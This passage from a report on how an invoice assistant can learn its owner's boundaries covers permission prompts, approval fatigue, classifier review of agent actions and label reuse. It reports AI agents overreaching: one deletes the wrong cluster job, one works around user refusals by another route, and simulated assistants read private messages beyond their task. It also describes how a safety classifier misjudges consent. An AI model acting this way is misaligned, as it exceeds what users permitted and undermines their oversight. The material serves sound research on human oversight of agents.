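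The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so the learner may end up no safer than the person it asks. The 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that without one it may be better to avoid the application. In the simulations in *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), an expert who often chose at random slowed learning, and one whose choices consistently fitted a different world could leave the learner worse off than no advice would have.

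### Training agents to ask at the right time

Language models often ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises one benchmark in which ten models tended not to ask for clarification, especially late in a dialogue, and another in which agents made up missing details instead of asking for them.

An agent can also ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points during the work. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of tasks involving software tools.

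| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Learning the goal halfway through was hardly better than never learning it, and getting the right data near the end was worse than never getting it, although some of these results rest on few tasks. Missing rules and thresholds are closer to what the invoice assistant has to learn. On software repairs, the success rate was 0.81 when these were supplied after 10% of the work and 0.68 when they were supplied after 90%, compared with 0.56 when they were never supplied.

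When agents could choose whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and their first question came about halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the rates may no longer hold, but the harm from learning the goal late should depend more on the task than on the model.

Several groups now train agents to ask better questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has the agent ask a question only if it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve the agent's use of tools. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer, so a polite question earns no reward if the reply isn't useful.

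Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, took the user's effort into account when scoring an agent's questions. A simulated user knew the full instructions, and the agent saw a vague version. The agent lost 0.1 points for each question the user could not answer and 0.5 for each that would have required extra work from the user, such as reading the code. It earned a bonus of 0.05 if the full instructions answered all its questions. The next table gives scores out of 100 for finding the parts of a program that need changing.

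| Agent | Task success | Sessions with low user effort | Followed the user's preferences about questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| The same model, trained only for task success | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| The same model, trained with all the rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Penalizing the agent for demanding effort from the user barely reduced its task success, and far more sessions required little effort from the user. Training for task success alone made the agent worse at respecting preferences such as "ask only at the beginning". People who worked with the trained agents on coding tasks were also more satisfied.

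However, Sun and colleagues define an easy question as one that the hidden instructions already answer. The owner has no such instructions. A question about gifts to clients might take her ten minutes of thought and still be the most valuable one the assistant could ask, but an agent trained this way would learn to avoid it.

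## Asking users to approve an agent's actions

Few people will hold a labelling session with their AI agent, but many answer *permission prompts*, in which the agent names one action, such as running a command or paying a bill, and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. Each prompt is a membership query about an action. Since the agent has to ask anyway, a designer may want to use the answers as labels to learn when the agent can stop asking.

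The invoice assistant has to learn which invoices it may pay without asking, and the owner's answers to its prompts are imperfect evidence of that. Each answer covers only whether it may pay one invoice now. The owner might approve a $900 invoice because she has just checked it against the contract, and still want to check the next one herself. She may also say yes just to get her bills paid and get on with her day. And because the assistant asks only about payments it proposes, she gets no prompt when it wrongly holds an invoice back.

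In their study of data sharing, Wu and colleagues distinguished one-time approval from standing permission by offering four answers: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, and never share. When the agent requested data that a task needed, people chose "always share" 34% of the time and "never share" 11% on average. The remaining answers, more than half, applied only to the current request.

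### Routine approvals

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for its work.

Most commands are safe, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. But the high approval rate limits how much a learner can get from each answer. By the entropy formula, an answer that is "yes" 97% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits on average, compared with up to 0.96 bits for the answer to a plan.

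Many users also admit they don't read the prompts closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time, a pattern known as *approval fatigue*. Even a careful reader may learn little from a prompt that shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

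Some users avoid the prompts by writing rules that are far too broad. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. A user who approves ten harmless Python commands and then allows every Python command has set a boundary that includes a huge number of cases they have never considered.

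### One dangerous command

To test how well people review prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, though approving it had no effect.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. A classifier, a model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed six that testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

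Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Fatigue may not explain all of it, because people who click through quickly reach more prompts. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had had something to lose. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

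The command was also clearly dangerous, so the study does not show how people judge borderline cases. But someone who approves an obviously dangerous command has probably not read it, and would not have read a borderline one either. If the owner approves requests without reading them, we can learn little about her boundary from her answers. Suppose, as before, that 3% of the payments the assistant proposes are unacceptable and that she mistakenly refuses 2% of the acceptable ones.

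| Unacceptable payments she refuses | Chance that a payment is unacceptable after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% | 58% |
| 14% | 2.6% | 18% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 7% |

If a user catches 14% of the bad payments, her "yes" lowers the chance that a payment is bad only from 3% to 2.6%. Her "no" is more informative, but more than four out of five payments she rejects are still good.

People are much better at spotting dangerous commands when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which about a third of the commands were threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. Threats are much rarer in real use, so users have less reason to look for them.

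Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm. People who keep manual approval may do riskier work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the approval prompts.

### What a classifier misses

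Recognising a dangerous command is easier than working out what a user has agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The invoice assistant would face the same problem if the owner said "pay the plumber" and two plumbers had sent bills.

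Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat approval of one action as permission for the next similar one. A learner that treats each "yes" as a label for all similar cases would make the same mistake.

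The classifier works in two stages. The first, a quick check, missed only 6.6% of the 52 unwanted actions but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The second reasons more closely about the blocked actions, which reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but let more of the unwanted actions through. Anthropic concluded that the classifier is much better than skipping permissions but arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

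### Rules written in advance

Users could avoid most prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the day's errands, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages. Yan calls these actions *overreach*.

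One group approved or refused every action. For another, a language model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Own rules |
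|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate for prompts about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. They also blocked less than people with automatic review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

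Participants left most decisions open, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, 148 excess actions went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Both actions involving private information exceeded the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the errands, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

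The approval rate may be high partly because people who had chosen "never" did not see the prompts. But this can't explain the whole difference. Of the 23 people who chose "ask" for private information, 17 then let the assistant read their private messages, and two others had allowed it in advance. In total, 19 of 35 people (54%) allowed it, compared with 35% of the people who approved each action.

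Participants also approved excess actions that they had said, before the simulated day began, the assistant should never take. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases where a prompt concerned such an action. The wording may have contributed, because the earlier question described private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch", while the prompt read only "Read your private messages". Participants may have changed their minds, or they may not have noticed that the action went beyond the task.

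Yan added some people to the own-rules group later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger among the first 94 participants. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake. Users may also want an action that counts as overreach. Calling the airport to confirm the flight counted as overreach, but at least 84% of the people asked about it in each group approved it. Many of them may have wanted the call, in which case "yes" was the right label.

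### Predicting the answers

Wu and colleagues built a model that was 85.1% accurate with fuller histories and 66.9% accurate without any, but they measured this only on "always" and "never" answers. They excluded every answer that included "ask me next time", which probably removed many of the unclear cases.

Of the answers they kept, 69% were "always", so a program that shared everything would have been right slightly more often than the model without a history, but it would have ignored every refusal. Even with fuller histories, the model shared data in 15% of the cases where the user had chosen "never". Its high-confidence predictions covered only about a quarter of the requests.

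Wu and colleagues also found that people's choices were often consistent within a context. About 85% of participants allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment, and about as many did for smart-home devices, compared with 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel. These figures come from comparing answers about different kinds of data in a single sitting, so they don't measure self-agreement.

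People with variable preferences were especially hard to predict. In finance, they often shared savings goals but refused to share bank account numbers. The model was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time, and it would have withheld them in 87.5% of the cases where the user had chosen "always". An invoice assistant that relied on these predictions would keep asking about payments its owner had already decided to allow.

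### Three different measures

The studies gave people different reasons to pay attention and measured success differently. This may explain why the testers failed to stop a dangerous command, while Wu and colleagues found that people made steady, predictable choices.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Approve commands while coding | Supervise a simulated day | Answer 20 hypothetical questions about sharing data |
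| Reason to be alert | One dangerous prompt among routine ones | Seven of 18 actions exceeded the task | Questions about privacy beforehand, and warnings about unnecessary requests |
| Measure of success | The person refuses the command | The person or a rule blocks what the task did not require | The model predicts the person's own lasting choice |

Users' answers can be easy to predict even when they are careless. A program that approved everything would match 97% of users' answers in Claude Code, but it would also let every dangerous command through. In the study by Wu and colleagues, when participants mistook unnecessary data for something the task needed, they shared it 78% of the time. A model that learns from such answers gets better at predicting them by copying the mistake.

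Yan's results also suggest that people's answers to hypothetical questions may not predict what they do when an agent is waiting for their approval. None of these studies gave anyone the same borderline request twice, so they can't show how often someone who approved a request after thinking it over would have refused it on another day.

### Asking about plans and kinds of payment

The assistant could begin each week with a plan: pay the 14 routine invoices, pay the plumber without a purchase order, and hold back the whisky invoice. The owner would then see the doubtful invoices together instead of one at a time among routine prompts. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people consider them, though users may reject a plan because they prefer another technical approach, not because it goes beyond what they permitted.

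Rejecting a whole plan doesn't show which step the owner objected to. She should therefore be able to strike out or change individual payments, which gives each one its own label. Once she has approved the plan, the assistant needs to interrupt her only before doing something the plan doesn't cover.

She could also approve a kind of payment, if it is narrow enough. In Yan's study, three of the four categories contained both necessary and excess actions, so either "allow" or "never" would have been wrong for some actions in each of those three. Yan suggests using repeated answers to propose a narrower rule, such as one for a single recipient, and having the user confirm it.

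For example, after the owner approves several phone bills, the assistant might propose paying the phone company up to $80 a month. Before she confirms, it should show her an $80 bill and ask whether it could pay that one without checking. Her answer labels a case near the boundary of a rule that the earlier approvals only suggested. If she would rather choose "ask", the assistant should tell her how many of last month's invoices would have triggered a prompt.

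### Fewer prompts with more in them

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used a simulated reviewer to test whether a system should ration its prompts. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of prompts, called its capacity. Each prompt beyond that lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 prompts, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system asked about all 125 actions in the test, and 42% got through when it asked about only the riskiest 64%.

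This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not test it with people. The best number of prompts for a real user depends on how quickly they tire. The assistant can use the ask-or-act rule to choose which prompts to keep. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

Claude Code has limited its prompts in this way since August 2026, when the classifier became the default for new sessions on several plans. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

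The prompts that remain should describe what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the individual invoices.

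They had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like this, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
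| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further improvement from the log to a stated consequence could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to read closely than a user who rarely sees an unsafe one. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description, which is another reason to show fewer of them.

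For the split payment, the assistant could replace "Pay $400?" with "This is the second half of an $800 job, and your limit is $500 per job." It should also say whether the owner could get the money back. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that software practitioners weighed whether they could undo an action, and it recommends showing this in the prompt.

### What to record from each answer

A "yes" gives the assistant permission to make a payment, even if the answer is useless as a label. The assistant should therefore store the permission separately from anything it learns about the boundary.

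| The owner's response | What the assistant may do | What it may learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to one of many routine prompts | Make this payment | Nothing about the boundary |
| "Yes" to a rare prompt, after opening the invoice | Make this payment | That she accepts it today; it should ask whether she wants to see the next one |
| "Yes, always" | Make payments within the limits it showed her | "Inside" for the cases she looked at |
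| "Yes, but ask me next time" | Make this payment | "Outside" the set it may pay without asking |
| "No" | Hold this payment | "Outside" for this invoice, but not why |

Agents often respond to a refusal by looking for another way to finish the task. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by a different route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. If the owner refuses a bank transfer, she may object only to using the bank account, in which case the assistant could pay by card, or she may not want to pay the invoice at all. The prompt should let her choose between "not this way" and "not this invoice", because each answer would give the assistant a different label.

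The assistant can check whether her approvals are still worth learning from by occasionally including an invoice she would plainly refuse, such as a bill from a supplier that doesn't exist. She should agree to these tests beforehand, and the test invoices should never be paid, whatever she answers. If she approves one, the assistant should stop using as labels any "yes" answers she has given since the last test she caught.

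## Testing the learned rule and reusing its labels

Once the assistant has a rule that fits the owner's answers, the owner will want to know how often it will be wrong about next year's invoices, and she may also want to reuse her labels when a better model comes out. Her labels are a poor guide to the error rate and may not suit a new model, because the assistant chose most of the invoices for being hard to predict. The labeled invoices include far more borderline cases than the firm normally receives, a mismatch known as *sampling bias*.

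### A better limit that the learner never finds

Sampling bias can leave a learner with the wrong rule no matter how many questions it asks. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) shows this with four groups of points on a line. In terms of invoices, suppose the only kind of rule the assistant can learn is a limit on the amount.

| Amount | Share of invoices | The owner's label |
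|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 45% | Inside |
| $300 to $350, all from an advertising agency she likes to check | 5% | Outside |
| $480 to $520 | 5% | Inside up to $500, outside above |
| Over $800 | 45% | Outside |

No limit fits all her answers. The best limit is about $250, which misclassifies only the invoices between $480 and $500, which make up 2.5% of the total.

The assistant starts with ten random invoices. There is a 35% chance that all ten come from the two large groups. If they do, it sets its first limit halfway between the largest amount she accepted and the smallest she refused, at about $500, and asks about the invoice closest to that limit. Every later question is also about an invoice near $500, and her answers keep confirming the limit. The assistant never asks about the agency's invoices because it is confident that she would accept them. It pays them all, so it is wrong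 about 5% of all invoices, twice as many as necessary.

More labels don't help, because they all come from the same narrow range. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse when cases have many features, because there are then more places where a neglected group could be.

### Random questions and weights

The assistant could choose one question in five at random. In 100 questions, it would then ask about one agency invoice on average. But if it picks the limit with the fewest errors, that one label won't change its choice. About 80 of its labels are for invoices near $500, and she accepted half of them. A limit of $250 would get those 40 labels wrong, while a limit of $500 would get only the agency label wrong.

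*Importance weights* correct the error count. The weight of a label is the chance that a random draw would have picked that case, divided by the chance that the learner would pick it. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 invoices, 500 of them near $500. A random draw picks any particular invoice with probability 0.0001. The assistant picks a given invoice near $500 with probability 0.2/10,000 + 0.8/500 = 0.00162, and any other with probability 0.2/10,000 = 0.00002. The weights are therefore about 0.06 for an invoice near $500 and 5 for any other. The agency label now counts as 5 errors against the $500 limit, and the 40 accepted labels near $500 count as about 2.5 errors against the $250 limit. The assistant switches to $250.

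The weights are right on average, but a single run depends on chance. For example, 20 random questions have a 36% chance of including no agency invoice, which leaves nothing to weight. *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, controls this variability and proves bounds on the number of labels its method needs.

In a pool, the chances also change with every question, because the learner doesn't ask about the same case twice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that allow for this. If the learner labels M cases from a pool of N, and *q* is the chance it had of picking the *m*-th case at that moment, the weight of that case is

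*v* = 1 + (N − M)/(N − *m*) × (1/((N − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1).

If every choice is random, *q* is 1/(N − *m* + 1) and every weight is 1. For the first of the assistant's 100 questions, the weight is 0.07 for an invoice near $500 and 4.96 for any other. The average of the weighted errors is an unbiased estimate of a rule's error rate if the rule does not depend on those labels.

The correction works only if every remaining case has some chance of being picked. An assistant that always asks about the highest-scoring invoice gives the others no chance, and weighting can't make up for labels it could never have collected. It has to include some random questions or use its scores to set each invoice's probability of being picked.

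### Sampling from clusters

Dasgupta and Hsu avoid the problem differently. Their method first sorts the unlabeled cases into a tree of clusters, with similar cases in the same branch. It then asks about random cases from each cluster and splits a cluster if the labels are mixed. Once a cluster's labels are nearly all the same, it asks about that cluster only occasionally. At the end, it gives every case the majority label of its cluster, and any learner can train on the result. The agency's invoices probably resemble each other enough to form a cluster, and asking about a few at random would show that the owner refuses them.

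Sampling from clusters is especially good at finding rare classes. In a set of 43,500 records from seven classes, the rarest class had about six records (0.014%). Random sampling needed over 8,000 questions to find at least one record from every class, while sampling from clusters needed 880.

On handwritten digits, sampling from clusters worked better than asking near the boundary for roughly the first 2,000 labels. After that, the remaining clusters mixed digits that are easily confused, such as 3, 5 and 8, and asking near the boundary worked better. Sampling from clusters also depends on the clusters matching the labels. For newsgroup posts, clusters based on plain word counts were poor, so Dasgupta and Hsu had to process the text further.

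### When the bias helps

Correcting the bias does not always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that their corrective weights improved the predictions of a straight line fitted to actively chosen points, but made results about the same or slightly worse for neural networks trained to recognise images of digits and clothing.

They attribute this to a second bias. A flexible network fits its training labels better than it fits new cases, so its training error is too low. Actively chosen cases are harder than average, which makes the training error too high. The two biases partly cancel out, so removing only one can do harm. A spending limit is too simple to overfit much, so the assistant should use the weights when it learns one. If it trains a large network on her answers, it may do better without the weights. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights to test either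 kind of finished model, because testing involves no fitting.

### Reusing labels with another model

A firm is likely to replace its assistant's model long before its invoices change. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested whether labels chosen by one model are useful for training another. The models were a support vector machine (SVM), which worked from word counts, and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. The table gives each model's accuracy at telling subjective sentences from objective ones after training on about 1,600 labels.

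| Model trained | Random labels | Chosen by the SVM | Chosen by the CNN | Chosen by the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 87.5% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| CNN | 87.9% | 87.6% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| LSTM | 86.7% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 87.6% |

The LSTM did better when trained on examples it had selected for labeling than on random ones, but examples selected by the CNN made it do worse than random ones did. The CNN did slightly better with the LSTM's selections than with its own. Across four text-classification datasets, examples selected by a different model beat random ones in only 37.5% of comparisons, compared with 60.9% for examples selected by the same model. Results were better for finding names in text, where even examples selected by a different model consistently helped.

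Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*. They tested 72 transfers among BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models already trained on large amounts of text. They collected 1,500 labels in each run and compared performance over the whole run with performance using labels for randomly chosen examples. They counted a transfer as neutral if the difference was not statistically significant.

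| How the first model chose cases | Helped / neutral / hurt | The same, ignoring the first 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | 10 / 3 / 11 | 19 / 2 / 3 |
| Most varied | 10 / 10 / 4 | 16 / 6 / 2 |
| Uncertain and varied (a method called BADGE) | 20 / 2 / 2 | 21 / 3 / 0 |
| All | 40 / 15 / 17 | 56 / 11 / 5 |

The two studies disagree partly because Lowell and colleagues counted every result that was not above random as a failure, even if the difference was tiny. But this can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included the subjectivity data, with similar numbers of labels, and all 18 transfers that Jelenić and colleagues tried on it helped.

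The most likely reason is that the three later models are much more alike than the earlier ones were. They have similar designs and had similar training before they saw any of the labels, so the same cases tend to be difficult for all three. Jelenić and colleagues found that labels transferred better when the two models would have chosen similar cases at each step, although the correlations were weak. This similarity depended more on the method of choosing cases than on which models were used.

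This may also explain why the first 500 labels matter so much. A learner that selects cases only by uncertainty tends to choose many similar ones from one part of the boundary, and another model may start with a different part. With enough labels, both models' choices cover most of the boundary. BADGE spreads its choices along the boundary from the start. An assistant that will ask its owner only 100 questions should vary them if she may want to reuse the answers.

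### Evidence from large language models

Direct evidence on large language models is scarce. In *An Active Learning Framework for Inclusive Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), actively chosen data also improved models that weren't used to choose it. Mistral 7B scored 89.3% on writing counter-narratives with this data, compared with 85.8% with standard fine-tuning. The gains were smaller on an easier task, changing the style of a text.

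Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 is about choosing existing training text, which doesn't require anyone to answer questions. In *BLADE* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters scored 32.3 after training on random text, 37.2 after training on text chosen by a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 43.8 after training on text it had chosen itself. The smaller model's choices therefore gave less than half the improvement over random text that the larger model's own choices gave.

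Transfer seems more reliable between related models. *SPICE* (2026) reports that small Qwen2 models chose useful data for larger ones, while data chosen by LLaMA2-7B worked poorly for Qwen2-7B. But in *Learn Less, Evolve More* (2026), data that a small Llama model chose for a Qwen model gave small, mostly positive gains over random choice. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also found that a small model sometimes chose better data for a large model than the large model did for itself.

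In *σTransfer*, Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason why related models can choose the same cases to label. They adjust how a network's uncertainty is calculated so that the uncertainty stays stable as the network gets wider. Under their conditions, two sufficiently wide versions of the same network then pick the same case. The result does not cover switching to a different family of models.

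Active selection may also bring little benefit that could transfer. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to seven billion parameters on pairs of their own answers, with other models judging which answer was better. Actively chosen pairs gave no consistent advantage over random ones, and each round of active selection took about 20 times as long. Active selection most clearly helped Gemma-2B, a weak model whose general abilities sometimes collapsed with random pairs.

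Melikidze and colleagues found large gains from choosing pairs with a big gap in quality. Their pairs came from 30 models, so the answers probably varied more than a single model's would. Oh and colleagues also tested only one way of choosing, and neither study used human answers. The owner's labels also differ because no language model could have learned in its earlier training which invoices she wants to see.

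### Measuring how often the rule is wrong

The labels the assistant collected while learning can make its rule look much worse than it is. Suppose the rule is wrong on 20% of borderline invoices, which make up 5% of the total, and on about 0.5% of the others. Its real error rate is about 1.5%. But if 80 of her 100 labels are for borderline invoices, the rule will be wrong on about 16% of the labeled invoices.

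The labels can also make a rule look more accurate than it is. In the advertising agency example, the $500 limit matched every label the assistant had collected but misclassified 5% of all invoices.

The owner should therefore label a fresh random sample after the assistant has settled on a rule. The sample must include both invoices the rule would pay and invoices it would hold back. If she finds no errors in 300 invoices, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The upper limit is about 1.6% with one error and 2.6% with three. This is the same calculation as for the random cases that stand in for an equivalence query. If the assistant changes its rule in response to these errors, it needs a new sample for the next test.

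The assistant should not show her its decisions during the test, because she may just approve them. If she saw them and noticed only 14% of the errors, finding none in 300 decisions would show only that the real error rate is below about 7%.

### Rare cases and changing answers

A random sample can easily miss rare cases that could do serious damage, such as invoices from a known supplier that give new bank details, which may be a sign of fraud. The assistant should test these separately by having the owner label a random sample of them. If she finds no errors in 60, the error rate for these invoices is below about 5%. If the firm has received fewer than 60, she can label them all. Invented invoices can reveal further mistakes, but they can't show how often they will occur.

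The owner's inconsistency also limits what a test can measure. Suppose she departs from her usual answer 14% of the time on borderline invoices, which again make up 5% of the total. A rule that always predicted her usual answer would appear to be wrong on 0.7% of invoices, and would have only a 12% chance of making no apparent errors on a test of 300.

To find out how many errors are real, the assistant can ask her again later about the invoices where she and the rule disagreed. It should mix in some where they agreed, because if it repeated only the disagreements, her changes of mind could only improve the rule's score.

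A rule can also agree with her more often than she agrees with herself. This does not mean the test was faulty, since a rule that always predicts her usual answer would do the same.

### Choosing which cases to test

In *active testing*, the assistant also chooses the test cases, picking those whose labels will help most in estimating the error rate, and weights the results to correct for this choice. Take the rule that is wrong about 20% of borderline invoices and 0.5% of the others. A random sample of 300 invoices would include about 15 borderline ones. If the assistant tested 69 borderline invoices and 231 others, and weighted the results by each group's share of all invoices, the typical error of its estimate would fall from 0.70 to 0.50 percentage points. It would need a rough idea of both error rates beforehand to find the best split.

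*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict where the tested model was likely to go wrong. The surrogate was given a few labelled examples in its prompt and needed no further training. The method favoured test cases where the two models disagreed, and corrected the resulting bias with the weights of Farquhar and colleagues. Across four text-classification datasets, the median error of its estimates was 32% lower than with random test cases. A surrogate with seven billion parameters was good enough to test a model with 70 billion.

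These results use a score that also depends on the model's confidence, so the saving may differ for a simple count of wrong decisions. The method also did badly in one case because of wrong labels. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 cases that were most surprising to the tested model and found that 75% of the labels were wrong. After they removed the most surprising cases, the method worked again.

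The weights probably make such mistakes more harmful. The method rarely picks a case that both models are sure about, so it gives the label a large weight when it does. If the owner mislabels a routine invoice, that one mistake could distort the estimate. For a first test, a plain random sample is safer and easier to explain to her. Active testing is more useful when labels are hard to get and someone can check the surprising ones.

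### What to keep for the next model

Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, revisit what Settles called the "test of time" problem, in which the data a model chose for labeling may remain in use after the model is no longer useful. They recommend that researchers report every detail of how they chose their data and publish the resulting datasets. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) adds that developers should keep the selection rule under version control, because changing it also changes which cases the labels cover.

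The invoice assistant already saves the whole invoice with each label, in case the owner changes her mind. A new model will need further records.

| What to store | How it helps later |
|---|---|
| Every answer to each invoice, including repeats and "I can't say" | A new model can tell firm answers from doubtful ones |
| Why the assistant asked: a random draw, a borderline case, a permission prompt, a complaint or an invented case | The firm can separate representative labels from the rest |
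| The chance the assistant had of picking the invoice, and the pool it picked from | The firm can calculate weights, which it can't reconstruct afterwards |
| The versions of the model and the selection rule | The firm can see which labels depend on the old model's weaknesses |
| The assistant's prediction before the owner answered | The firm can compare models without running the old one again |
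| The random test sample, kept out of all training | Every new model can take the same test |

When the firm changes models, it can train the new one on the stored labels and compare it with the old one on the test sample. If the owner has changed her mind about a kind of invoice, she first has to review the affected labels. If the new model does worse, she should answer questions about some randomly chosen invoices before it starts choosing invoices itself. This comparison will reveal only large losses in accuracy. The LSTM's accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower when it was trained on the labels collected for the CNN than on labels for randomly chosen examples, a difference of fewer than three additional errors in a sample of 300 invoices.
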